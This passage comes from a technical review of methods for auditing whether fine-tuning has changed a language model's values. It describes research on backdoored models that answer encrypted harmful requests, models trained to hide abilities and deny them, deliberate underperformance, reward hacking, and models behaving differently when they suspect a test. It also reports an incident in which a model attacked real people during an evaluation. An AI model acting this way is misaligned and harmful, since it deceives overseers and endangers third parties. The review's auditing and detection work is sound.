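To test whether that late layer affected the model's recommendations, the researchers replaced its activations in the trained model with the original model's. The rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 points, while the same swap at an early layer had no significant effect. The reverse swap lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points. So the layer with the greatest divergence contributed to some of the harmful behaviour. But activations three layers from the output already contain much of the answer, as in the last-layer swaps used to study sycophancy, so the behaviour may have originated in an earlier layer.

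### Geometric stability scores

Geometric stability describes how consistently a model's activations place some texts close together and others far apart. Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, starts from a score for a single model. Software splits the coordinates at random into two halves, measures the distance between every pair of texts in each half, and correlates the two sets of distances, averaging over 30 splits. To compare two models, Raju instead correlates the distances in one with the distances in the other:

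drift = 1 − ρ(distances in the reference model, distances in the trained model)

Here ρ is a rank correlation, so the drift depends only on the order of the distances. Suppose three pairs of texts have distances of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.90. If the first two distances swap, ρ falls to 0.5 and the drift is 0.5, although the distances have barely changed. If the second instead grows from 0.11 to 0.80, the order stays the same and the drift is 0. With thousands of pairs, these effects partly average out.

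Raju compared 23 pairs of models with up to 7 billion parameters, nearly all of them a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The average drift was 25.1%, compared with 12.9% for the equivalent score, 1 − CKA. For Llama models, the figures were 34.0% and 6.5%. Raju concludes that CKA underestimates the effect of post-training because it doesn't detect rotation. But this version of the drift score doesn't detect rotation either, because it uses cosine distances, which rotation leaves unchanged. A more likely reason is that CKA gives more weight to the largest differences. The two percentages also have different units, so the higher one isn't necessarily more accurate.

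A better test is whether drift predicts a loss of ability. Raju added increasing noise to 26 sentence-embedding models and measured how much less accurately they classified sentiment. The rank correlation with lost accuracy was 0.927 for the drift score and 0.937 for CKA. With the alarm threshold set at 5% for both, the drift score crossed it first in 19 models and CKA in none, but a score that is generally higher will cross a fixed threshold sooner. In a separate test that did not depend on one threshold, the AUC was 0.990 for the drift score and 0.987 for CKA. The drift score's advantage over CKA is therefore small, but it did much better than Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other and measures the remaining mismatch. Procrustes distance gave false alarms in about 40% of the cases where accuracy had barely changed, compared with about 7% for the drift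 score.

Pythia 1B and a version pre-trained on a deduplicated copy of the same data had a drift of 10.6%, though neither was instruction-tuned. That is close to the 10.9% drift between Qwen2 0.5B and its instruction-tuned version, so a score of this size doesn't show that anyone has trained the model to behave differently. Formatting may have inflated other scores. Raju applied a chat template wherever a model had one, so if only the tuned version had one, the two models received different text.

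### Relative representations

Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*, describe each text by its similarity to a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. If e(x) is the activation for text x and a₁ … aₘ are the anchors, the relative representation is

r(x) = [cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₘ))]

Each model encodes the anchors separately, so the first number measures similarity to the first anchor in both models, even if training has rotated the activations.

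The researchers used 1,000 anchors to look for bias against social groups. They wrote neutral sentences about each group, such as one stating that its members go to the park, along with 100 positive and 100 negative sentences about other things. The bias score compares distances between relative representations:

B = mean distance to negative sentences − mean distance to positive sentences

ΔB = B(trained model) − B(reference model)

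A negative ΔB means the group has moved towards the negative sentences. CKA and drift measure only how much has changed, not in which direction.

To test the score, Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on harmless data and on partly harmful data. They then blended the weights of the two versions in five proportions, which gave seven versions of each model from safe to harmful. ΔB correlated significantly with changes in biased output in 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method, with correlations as strong as −0.84. Results were weakest for Gemma, with a correlation of −0.04 in one combination. On Llama, ΔB identified the more biased versions with an AUC of 0.964 on one benchmark, compared with 0.864 for CKA. Blending makes this an easier test than comparing separately trained models would be, because many properties change steadily across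 the series and would correlate with bias too.

The score was stable across training runs. With three random seeds, Llama's ΔB averaged 0.291 after the harmless training and −0.051 after the harmful training, with a standard deviation of 0.003 in both cases. The harmless training moved the score almost six times as far, so an auditor who looked only at the size of the change would have flagged the wrong model. The sign of the change correctly identified the harmfully trained model.

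The score only measures biases that its sentences cover. Many of the positive and negative sentences also describe moods, such as dancing with joy or crying in pain, so a general change in how a model represents mood could shift every group at once. Adding target sentences that mention no social group would test for this.

### Average differences on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave a trace even where the subject doesn't come up. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through the original and fine-tuned models and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

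δⱼ = average over passages of (h′ⱼ − hⱼ)

where hⱼ and h′ⱼ are the two models' middle-layer activations at token j. They translated δⱼ into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would then write about. One Qwen model had acquired a love of cats from training on sequences of numbers. Its list of words included "cat" and "kitty". This trace pointed to a preference, which is closer to a value than most of the training subjects in the study, although it was the only model of its kind.

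The study covered 33 fine-tuned models. An AI agent that received these readings and could ask the models five questions identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the readings did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. In a test of false-fact training, the traces remained when Minder and colleagues replaced the original chat model with its base model, so the auditor may not need the version from immediately before the suspect training.

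These traces depend heavily on the mix of training data. Minder and colleagues think they are a form of overfitting, because a model trained only on documents about cakes can reduce its errors by representing cakes all the time. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten synthetic documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average scores were no better than the score for naming the general topic. Mixing also weakened the implanted beliefs, sharply in Llama 3.2 1B but much less in the small Qwen and Gemma models, where the trace could largely disappear while much of the belief remained. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

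Averaging also hides some changes. If training moves half the texts by +3 along a direction and the other half by −3, the average difference is 0.

### When the measures disagree

Each measure discards different information, so the same change can look large on one measure and not show up on another. The following results come from the formulas and don't include sampling noise.

| What training does | Probe cosine | CKA | Drift | Average difference on unrelated text |
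|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the same constant to every activation | 1 | 1 | Usually above 0 | Equals the constant |
| Rotates every activation in the same way | Usually below 1 | 1 | 0 | Usually not 0 |
| Moves some disputed claims towards "true" and nothing else | 1, if the probe's training data exclude the claims | 1, unless the texts include the claims | 0, unless the texts include the claims | 0 |

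The persona study contains a disagreement of this kind. Character training turned the truth direction further than emergent misalignment did (cosines of 0.40 and 0.58) but moved its falsehoods less. The two cosines are reasonably comparable, since both come from layer 56 of the same Llama model and compare a retrained probe with the original. However, 0.40 is an average over 15 characters, while 0.58 comes from a single misaligned model, so we don't know how much the 0.58 would vary between training runs.

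Both results can hold because the cosine depends on the undisputed statements that train the probe, and the lift depends on where the disputed claims lie relative to them. Suppose the average false statement is at (0, 0), the average true one at (1, 0), and a claim about the aether at (0.2, 0). One kind of training rotates everything, moving the true average to (0.6, 0.8) and the claim to (0.12, 0.16). The cosine between the old and new directions is 0.6, but the claim's calibrated score is

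0.12 × 0.6 + 0.16 × 0.8 = 0.2

as it was before, so the lift is 0. Another kind of training leaves both averages in place and moves the claim to (0.5, 0). Now the cosine is 1 and the lift is 0.3.

Character training changes the voice of every answer, so it may do more of the first, while training on bad medical advice may do more of the second. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could do so by training a model to speak like Darwin while stating only modern science. If its truth direction rotated just as far, the character's voice alone would be enough to explain the rotation.

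### Harmless training that moves a lot, harmful training that moves little

A model that learns to answer every question in German will have different activations on almost every reply, and may favour exactly the same outcomes as before. By contrast, a model could learn a single harmful rule, such as leaving out safety warnings whenever a user mentions a particular company. Suppose the rule shifts activations by 5 units and applies to 10 of an auditor's 10,000 texts. The average shift is

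5 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.005

CKA and drift would hardly register it either, since nearly all the pairs they compare would be unchanged. Yet the rule could be as deep as any of the model's habits, in that it survives challenge and guides behaviour wherever it applies. Distance alone cannot measure this depth, because it leaves out how the model uses what has moved.

In the ΔB results, harmless training moved a model further. Drake and Eberstadt's models are another example, since training on secure code pushed them back towards their base model about as far as training on insecure code did.

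Stability can be just as uninformative. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) trained a classifier on a model's activations to recognise changes to a sentence's meaning, such as negation or a different quantity. They applied it without retraining to fine-tuned and distilled versions of seven models, and its accuracy never changed by more than about one percentage point. These versions still represent ordinary differences in meaning in much the same way. But a model with a new harmful rule would also need to understand negation and quantities, so this kind of stability isn't evidence against such a rule.

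Raju's steering experiments also suggest that an auditor has to measure the property of interest directly. In 35 sentence-embedding models, the label-free stability score barely predicted how much steering would disrupt sentiment classification (correlation 0.10), while a version that used sentiment labels predicted it very well (0.96). So an auditor who wants to find out whether a model's treatment of honesty has changed should include cases that involve honesty, not just a broad sample of text.

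### What to compare the movement with

The most useful control is a harmless fine-tune that starts from the same reference model and uses the same training method and settings, with a similar number of examples of similar length on the same topics. Ciaperoni and colleagues trained such a "placebo" on correct medical advice. The placebo model's rate of urgent-care recommendations did not change significantly, and swapping in the original model's late-layer activations did not raise it. The layer-by-layer CKA profile needs the same comparison, since any medical training might affect the late layers. Costa and Vicente also compared their harmful fine-tunes with both harmless ones and the original models.

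Repeating the harmless training with several seeds shows how much a score varies without any harmful content. If m is the audited model's score, the auditor can compute

excess = (m − mean of harmless runs) / standard deviation of harmless runs

Suppose three harmless runs have drifts of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, so their mean is 0.22 and their standard deviation is 0.02. A drift of 0.23 would be unremarkable, but 0.30 would be four standard deviations above the mean. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, so judging a borderline result would require more runs.

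The test texts should cover both the training topics and unrelated ones, and use the same format for every model. In Raju's comparison, the ratio of the drift score to 1 − CKA ranged from 1.44 on instructions to 2.37 on factual statements, so the choice of text affects how much the two measures disagree. For claims that training may have made more believable, the auditor also needs other claims on the same topics, like the matched falsehoods in the persona study.

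An auditor should also check that the measure can detect the kind of change in question. One way is to train a harmful rule into a copy of the reference model, mixing in enough ordinary data to avoid an artificially strong trace. If the measure misses the planted rule, a low score for the audited model is weak evidence that it has no such rule. Outside auditors rarely have the reference weights or the training recipe, so they will often need the developer's help. Ciaperoni and colleagues note that placebo controls depend on the provider making such versions available.

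## What representation stability can and cannot prove about values in an audit

Suppose an auditor has both versions of a model and a reliable way to compare their activations. It is tempting to interpret the comparison by two rules:

- If the representations are stable, the change in values is superficial.
- If the representations have shifted, the change in values is deep.

To test these rules, we need a definition of "deep" that doesn't mention representations. Slocum and colleagues counted a belief as deep partly because it resembled genuine knowledge internally. If an auditor did the same for values, the second rule would be partly true by definition. Here, we call a change in values deep if the model favours different outcomes across many kinds of decision, including ones unrelated to its training, and still does so when challenged and without a persona prompt.

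The two rules are separate claims. The first is that P(deep | stable) is low, and it fails when the auditor misses a real change. The second is that P(deep | shifted) is high, and it fails when there are too many false alarms.

### Stable representations with changed behaviour

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, trained models on moral judgements and tracked both their answers and their activations. They used 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions, and described each action by its strength in ten categories, such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. Their internal measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), tests whether actions that people judge alike also have similar activations:

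RSA = ρ(similarities between activations, similarities between human judgements)

Direct preference optimisation trained three Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b to prefer the human verdict. Their accuracy on new judgements rose to between 0.69 and 0.78, but RSA hardly moved from its starting value of about 0.05. A separate method trained the similarities between activations and did not use the models' answers. It raised RSA to between 0.24 and 0.28, while accuracy rose only slightly in the Qwen3 models and hardly changed in gpt-oss-20b.

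Preference training also made the models easier to misuse. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B from 26% to about 38%, whereas training the representations lowered it to 15%. An auditor who took the stable RSA as a sign that the change was superficial would have missed this loss of safety.

However, RSA compares the model's activations with human judgements, not with its activations before preference training. The training could have rearranged the activations without bringing them closer to the human pattern, and a score of 0.05 was already too near zero to fall much. The experiment shows that moral answers can change greatly while one RSA score stays flat, but it doesn't show that the activations stayed the same. A changed readout, like the ones Laubrock found for judgements of authorship, would also produce this result.

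An auditor can also miss a change because it appears only after a trigger. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, built nine models that answer encrypted harmful requests with encrypted harmful replies and behave normally on plain text. If a trigger appears in a share q of possible test texts, the chance that n random texts all miss it is

(1 − q)ⁿ

If each test prompt independently has probability q of triggering a hidden behavior, the chance that n prompts all miss it is (1 − q)^n, which is about 37% for q = 0.001 and n = 1,000. If the trigger is a secret cipher, q is practically zero for plain text, so testing more plain text does not help.

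Finally, the auditor may have no probe for the value that changed. Shenoy and colleagues describe a game in which one team trained models to hide their abilities and another team tried to identify them. The second team used ten methods, including probes, and none was reliable.

### Shifted representations without a deep change

Context alone can cause a false alarm, as when the "ethics" direction reversed on opposite day. Lampinen and colleagues describe this as a problem of construct validity, meaning that a direction may not measure what its name suggests. A rotation caused by a new writing style can also cause a false alarm.

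Harmless training moves representations too, which is why an auditor needs control models. But a control trained on harmless data is not necessarily a harmless model. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, cite evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals and increase sycophancy. They collected 213 fine-tuned models from a public website and had another model score their answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most compliant. For each category of harm, the shift is

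Δe = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of its base model

If a control model has a positive Δe, its training has already weakened its safety. Subtracting its internal movement from the audited model's could then hide a real change, so the auditor should check the controls' behaviour before using them.

### Facts, values and trade-offs

A truth probe scores claims, but a value shows in what a model chooses when it can't have everything. Suppose a model rates each possible reply by

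score = a × honesty + b × pleasantness

A model might score each reply as a × honesty + b × pleasantness and choose the one with the higher score. A blunt reply has an honesty of 1 and a pleasantness of 0, and a flattering reply has the reverse. If a = 2 and b = 1, the model chooses the blunt reply by 2 to 1. If training swaps a and b, it chooses the flattering reply by the same margin. The model can still represent how honest and how pleasant each reply is exactly as before, so probes for both properties would give the same readings even though its choice has changed.

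A security incident in July 2026 shows how far a model's actions can diverge from the facts it states. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test, through software they relied on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

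This looks like the model gave little weight to harm, but it also often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It may have represented them differently during the task than when it answered the question. A truth probe applied during the task could help distinguish a mistaken belief from a lack of concern, but it could not measure concern.

### What probes of ethical content detect

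Some moral probes detect only a sentence's topic. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trains a probe at each of 16 layers for each of six moral themes, including care and fairness, using moral sentences and matched neutral ones. Such a probe can detect that a sentence is about cruelty. A model that had come to favour cruelty would still need to recognise it, so the probe might work equally well after the change.

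Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring values by training probes to predict verdicts under five ethical frameworks. In Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy reached 95% for virtue ethics and 84% for utilitarianism. But a probe for commonsense morality did little better than chance on questions of justice, and its confidence stayed high when it was wrong. Later checks showed that the probes relied partly on surface features of the test questions.

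They also looked for cases in which two frameworks conflict. If p_d and p_u are the probabilities from the probes for duty-based and utilitarian ethics, the conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u), where c = 2|p − 0.5|

For p_d = 0.9 and p_u = 0.2, the probes differ by 0.7 and the lower confidence is 0.6, so C = 0.42. The models' answers varied more from sample to sample when C was high. This is some evidence that the probes register moral trade-offs, although harder questions could produce both the disagreement between probes and the variation in answers. C doesn't show which side the model would take.

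A component that affects moral answers may not be specific to morality. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested 14 models with 227 pairs of short phrases. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting a crying child and mocking a crying child. Others differed in manners, prudence, taste or the quality of evidence, and some involved no judgement of conduct. Five people who did not know the intended categories checked the pairs.

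In each model, the ten attention heads that most clearly affected moral answers carried the same share of the effect for moral pairs as for the other judgements of conduct (ratio 1.00, 97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 0.90. Many of the "moral" features found with sparse autoencoders mostly responded to that word. A shift in such a head or feature could therefore reflect a change in the model's morals, its manners or its response to a word.

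The models represented the difference between moral and other standards. In seven of eight models, removing or replacing the direction for the moral standard weakened the preference for the morally better option by 2 to 11%. The effect was specific, but most of the preference did not depend on that direction.

### A probe trained on choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, started from what models choose. They repeatedly gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B two tasks and let the model pick one to complete. From these choices, they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model favours the task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utility from the activation at the end of the task:

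estimated utility = w·x + b

On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics absent from the probe's training, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. In Gemma, adding the direction w to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's shifted the chance of choosing the first task between about 1% and 99%, depending on the sign. A random direction of the same size had no effect. These results are much better evidence of a preference than the ability to recognise moral language is.

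The researchers then prompted Gemma to be evil. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below matched benign ones by default, but 1.15 points above them under the evil prompt. The scores from a comparison probe built on a separate text-encoding model did not reverse, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the result. But steering along the original direction still controlled the evil persona's choices.

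In this experiment, the direction kept much of its function while the preference between harmful and benign tasks reversed, so a stable direction does not imply stable values. The readings also reversed without any change to the weights, so a reversal does not imply a deep change. The direction seems to encode what the active persona favours, so an auditor learns more from its readings on particular choices than from its stability.

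The preference probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, with average scores 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma. A rise in its score could therefore come from a changed belief. The probe measures overall preference, so an auditor can't use it alone to determine whether a model now gives less weight to honesty or more weight to pleasantness.

A valid probe for a particular value would need to meet several conditions:

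- Its training labels come from choices, including some in which following the value means giving up something else the model favours.
- It distinguishes the value from manners, prudence and general liking, and doesn't depend on a cue word or template.
- It works on topics absent from its training.
- Its reading changes when the model's preference changes, but not when only the style does.
- Moving activations along its direction changes the relevant choices more than moving them along a random direction.
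- It detects the change in models whose value researchers have deliberately altered.

No probe described here meets all the conditions. The probe from Gilg and colleagues does well on choices, new topics and steering, and the matched pairs from Liga and colleagues can be used to test whether a probe is specific.

### When models suspect a test

An auditor might give up on probes and simply observe what the model does. This works badly if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose it always behaves well under suspicion and otherwise misbehaves with probability m. If it suspects a share s of the tests, the auditor observes misbehaviour at a rate of

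(1 − s) × m

With s = 0.96 and m = 0.50, the observed rate is 2%. The 50% is invented. The 96% comes from a test described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), where UK AISI reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than believing it, and the figure does not show that the model behaved better as a result. The example is a worst case, which a low rate of misbehaviour in such tests cannot rule out.

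Anthropic also checked the model's internals for suspicion that it was being tested. An investigator used interpretability tools on each audit transcript, and a judge then scored how much awareness of a test had shaped the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the readings linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

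A test prompt can itself shift a model's activations, so reading them does not avoid the problem. If the trained version represents prompts as tests more often than its reference model does, their activations may differ on the same prompt even if their values are the same. Auditors can reduce this risk by using prompts that resemble ordinary use and by measuring how often each version represents them as tests.

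Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of alignment, because a well-aligned model and one hiding its values would both behave well.

### Asking the model about itself

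Developers can also train a model to report what it has learned. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model, giving each a known behaviour, such as acting as a mechanic who plays down safety problems. They then trained an introspection adapter, a single small set of added weights that makes each copy describe its own behaviour. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned version of the same model and ask whether it has any unusual tendencies.

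The adapter was tested on 56 models that had hidden behaviours and had been further trained not to confess them. An AI agent using the adapter identified 59% of the behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. These rates are somewhat generous because the agent had ten guesses per model. For seven of the nine models that help with encrypted harmful requests, the adapter revealed the willingness to help with harmful requests at least once, but its output never mentioned the cipher.

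The method is less convincing for values than for separate habits. One test model had learned dozens of ways to exploit the biases of a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Its answers disclosed 16 of 52 such behaviours with the adapter and two without it, but they never mentioned the goal that connected them, which was to get high scores. An auditor who saw only the list of behaviours might have treated them as unrelated.

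False reports are another problem. Models with none of the behaviours used to train the adapter often reported one anyway, especially the original model without fine-tuning. A report could also describe the character the adapter brings out rather than what guides the model in ordinary use. An auditor could check this by asking under several personas and then testing whether the reported tendency appears without the adapter.

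Yoshida and colleagues trained adapters to report unintended side effects, which is closer to what an auditor usually needs. Their design gives the adapter separate access to the original model's computation and to the change that fine-tuning adds. This design generally did better than the standard one, including on models and kinds of harm absent from its training. But the training labels come from models' answers to safety tests. If models behave better because they recognise those tests, the labels will understate the side effects, and the adapter will learn to understate them too.

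### A procedure for auditing one value

Each kind of evidence can fail on its own, so an audit should combine them. To investigate a concern such as "training has made the model value approval over honesty", the auditor could proceed as follows.

1. Write choices in which honesty costs the user's approval, along with matched choices on the same topics where honesty is not at stake. Include matched true and false statements to check for changes in belief. Keep the material close to ordinary use.
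2. Train several matched control models on harmless data, and check that they have kept their original behaviour.
3. Remove the persona prompt and any earlier conversation, then give identical text to the reference, audited and control models. Repeat this under a few other names and characters.
4. Read a frozen probe and a native probe for both truth and preference. If both show the same items changing by more than they do in the controls, a change in content is more likely than a rotation.
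5. Challenge the model's choices with objections, higher stakes and requests for reasons. Then test the same value in unrelated tasks, such as writing code or giving feedback on a report.
6. Copy the relevant activations from the reference model into the audited one, at a layer before the answer is nearly complete, and see whether the earlier choice returns. Try the reverse swap, and repeat both with a control model as the donor.

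Retraining a copy of the audited model on its earlier values can provide further evidence. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) found that models relearned a behaviour faster if they had learned it before, even after other training had weakened it. If the copy recovered its earlier values quickly, that would suggest they had left a trace. It would not show that the new values were superficial, because traces of both could coexist.

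Their theory also explains why the starting point matters. To a first approximation, the speed of improvement includes the factor

p × (1 − p)

where p is the probability of an acceptable answer. The factor is 0.25 when p = 0.50 but about 0.02 when p = 0.02, so the same data can improve the first model much faster whatever its history. A fair comparison needs models that start with similar rates of acceptable answers.

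The combined results support different conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and choices shift only with a persona prompt or long conversation | A temporary role | Training may have made the role easier to trigger |
| The shift appears by default but disappears under other names or characters | A changed default persona | The other name may act as an instruction |
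| The probe direction rotates, but native readings and choices match the controls | A change in style or coordinates | The test items may miss the relevant value |
| Readings match the controls, but choices change across contexts | A changed readout, or a value the probes miss | The change may still be deep |
| Readings change more than in the controls, but choices do not | A changed belief, or a representation the model does not use for these choices | The model may suspect a test |
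| Readings and choices both change across personas and tasks, the choices survive challenge, and swapping activations restores the old choices | A deep change in the tested value | The swap may also carry information about something else |
| Nothing differs from the controls | No detected change in the tested value | A trigger or an untested value may be involved |

The last row is useful evidence only if the same procedure can detect a planted change. Training a model to do well on a measure also makes that measure less informative.

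### How often an alarm would be right

Even a fairly accurate test produces mostly false alarms when deep changes are rare. Suppose auditors test 1,000 models, 2% of which have deeply changed values. The test detects 80% of the changed models and gives a false alarm for 10% of the others.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeply changed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not deeply changed | 98 | 882 | 980 |
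| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The chance that an alarm is correct is

P(deep | alarm) = 16 / (16 + 98) ≈ 14%

After an alarm, the probability that the model's values have changed rises from 2% to 14%, which justifies a closer look but not the conclusion that they have changed. Without an alarm, the probability falls to 4/886, or about 0.5%. For half of all alarms to be correct at the same detection rate, auditors would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about 1.6%.

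A second test with the same error rates would leave about 13 true alarms and 10 false ones, so 57% of the models that failed both tests would have deeply changed. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Errors in two measures of the same activations probably aren't, because a new writing style could set off both. A test of the model's choices in unrelated tasks is likely to add more information.

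The same reasoning applies to self-reports. With the adapter from Shenoy and colleagues, models that secretly underperformed claimed to be underperforming in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not underperform. One such claim therefore multiplies the odds that a model is underperforming on purpose by about 2.1. If 2% of models do this, a single claim raises the probability only to about 4%. Repeating the question would help less than independent evidence, because a model prone to false confessions may repeat them.

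The starting probability also depends on what the auditor knows about the training. If the developer had used data from a source that makes a deep change 30% likely, the same alarm from the first test would raise the probability to

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 77%
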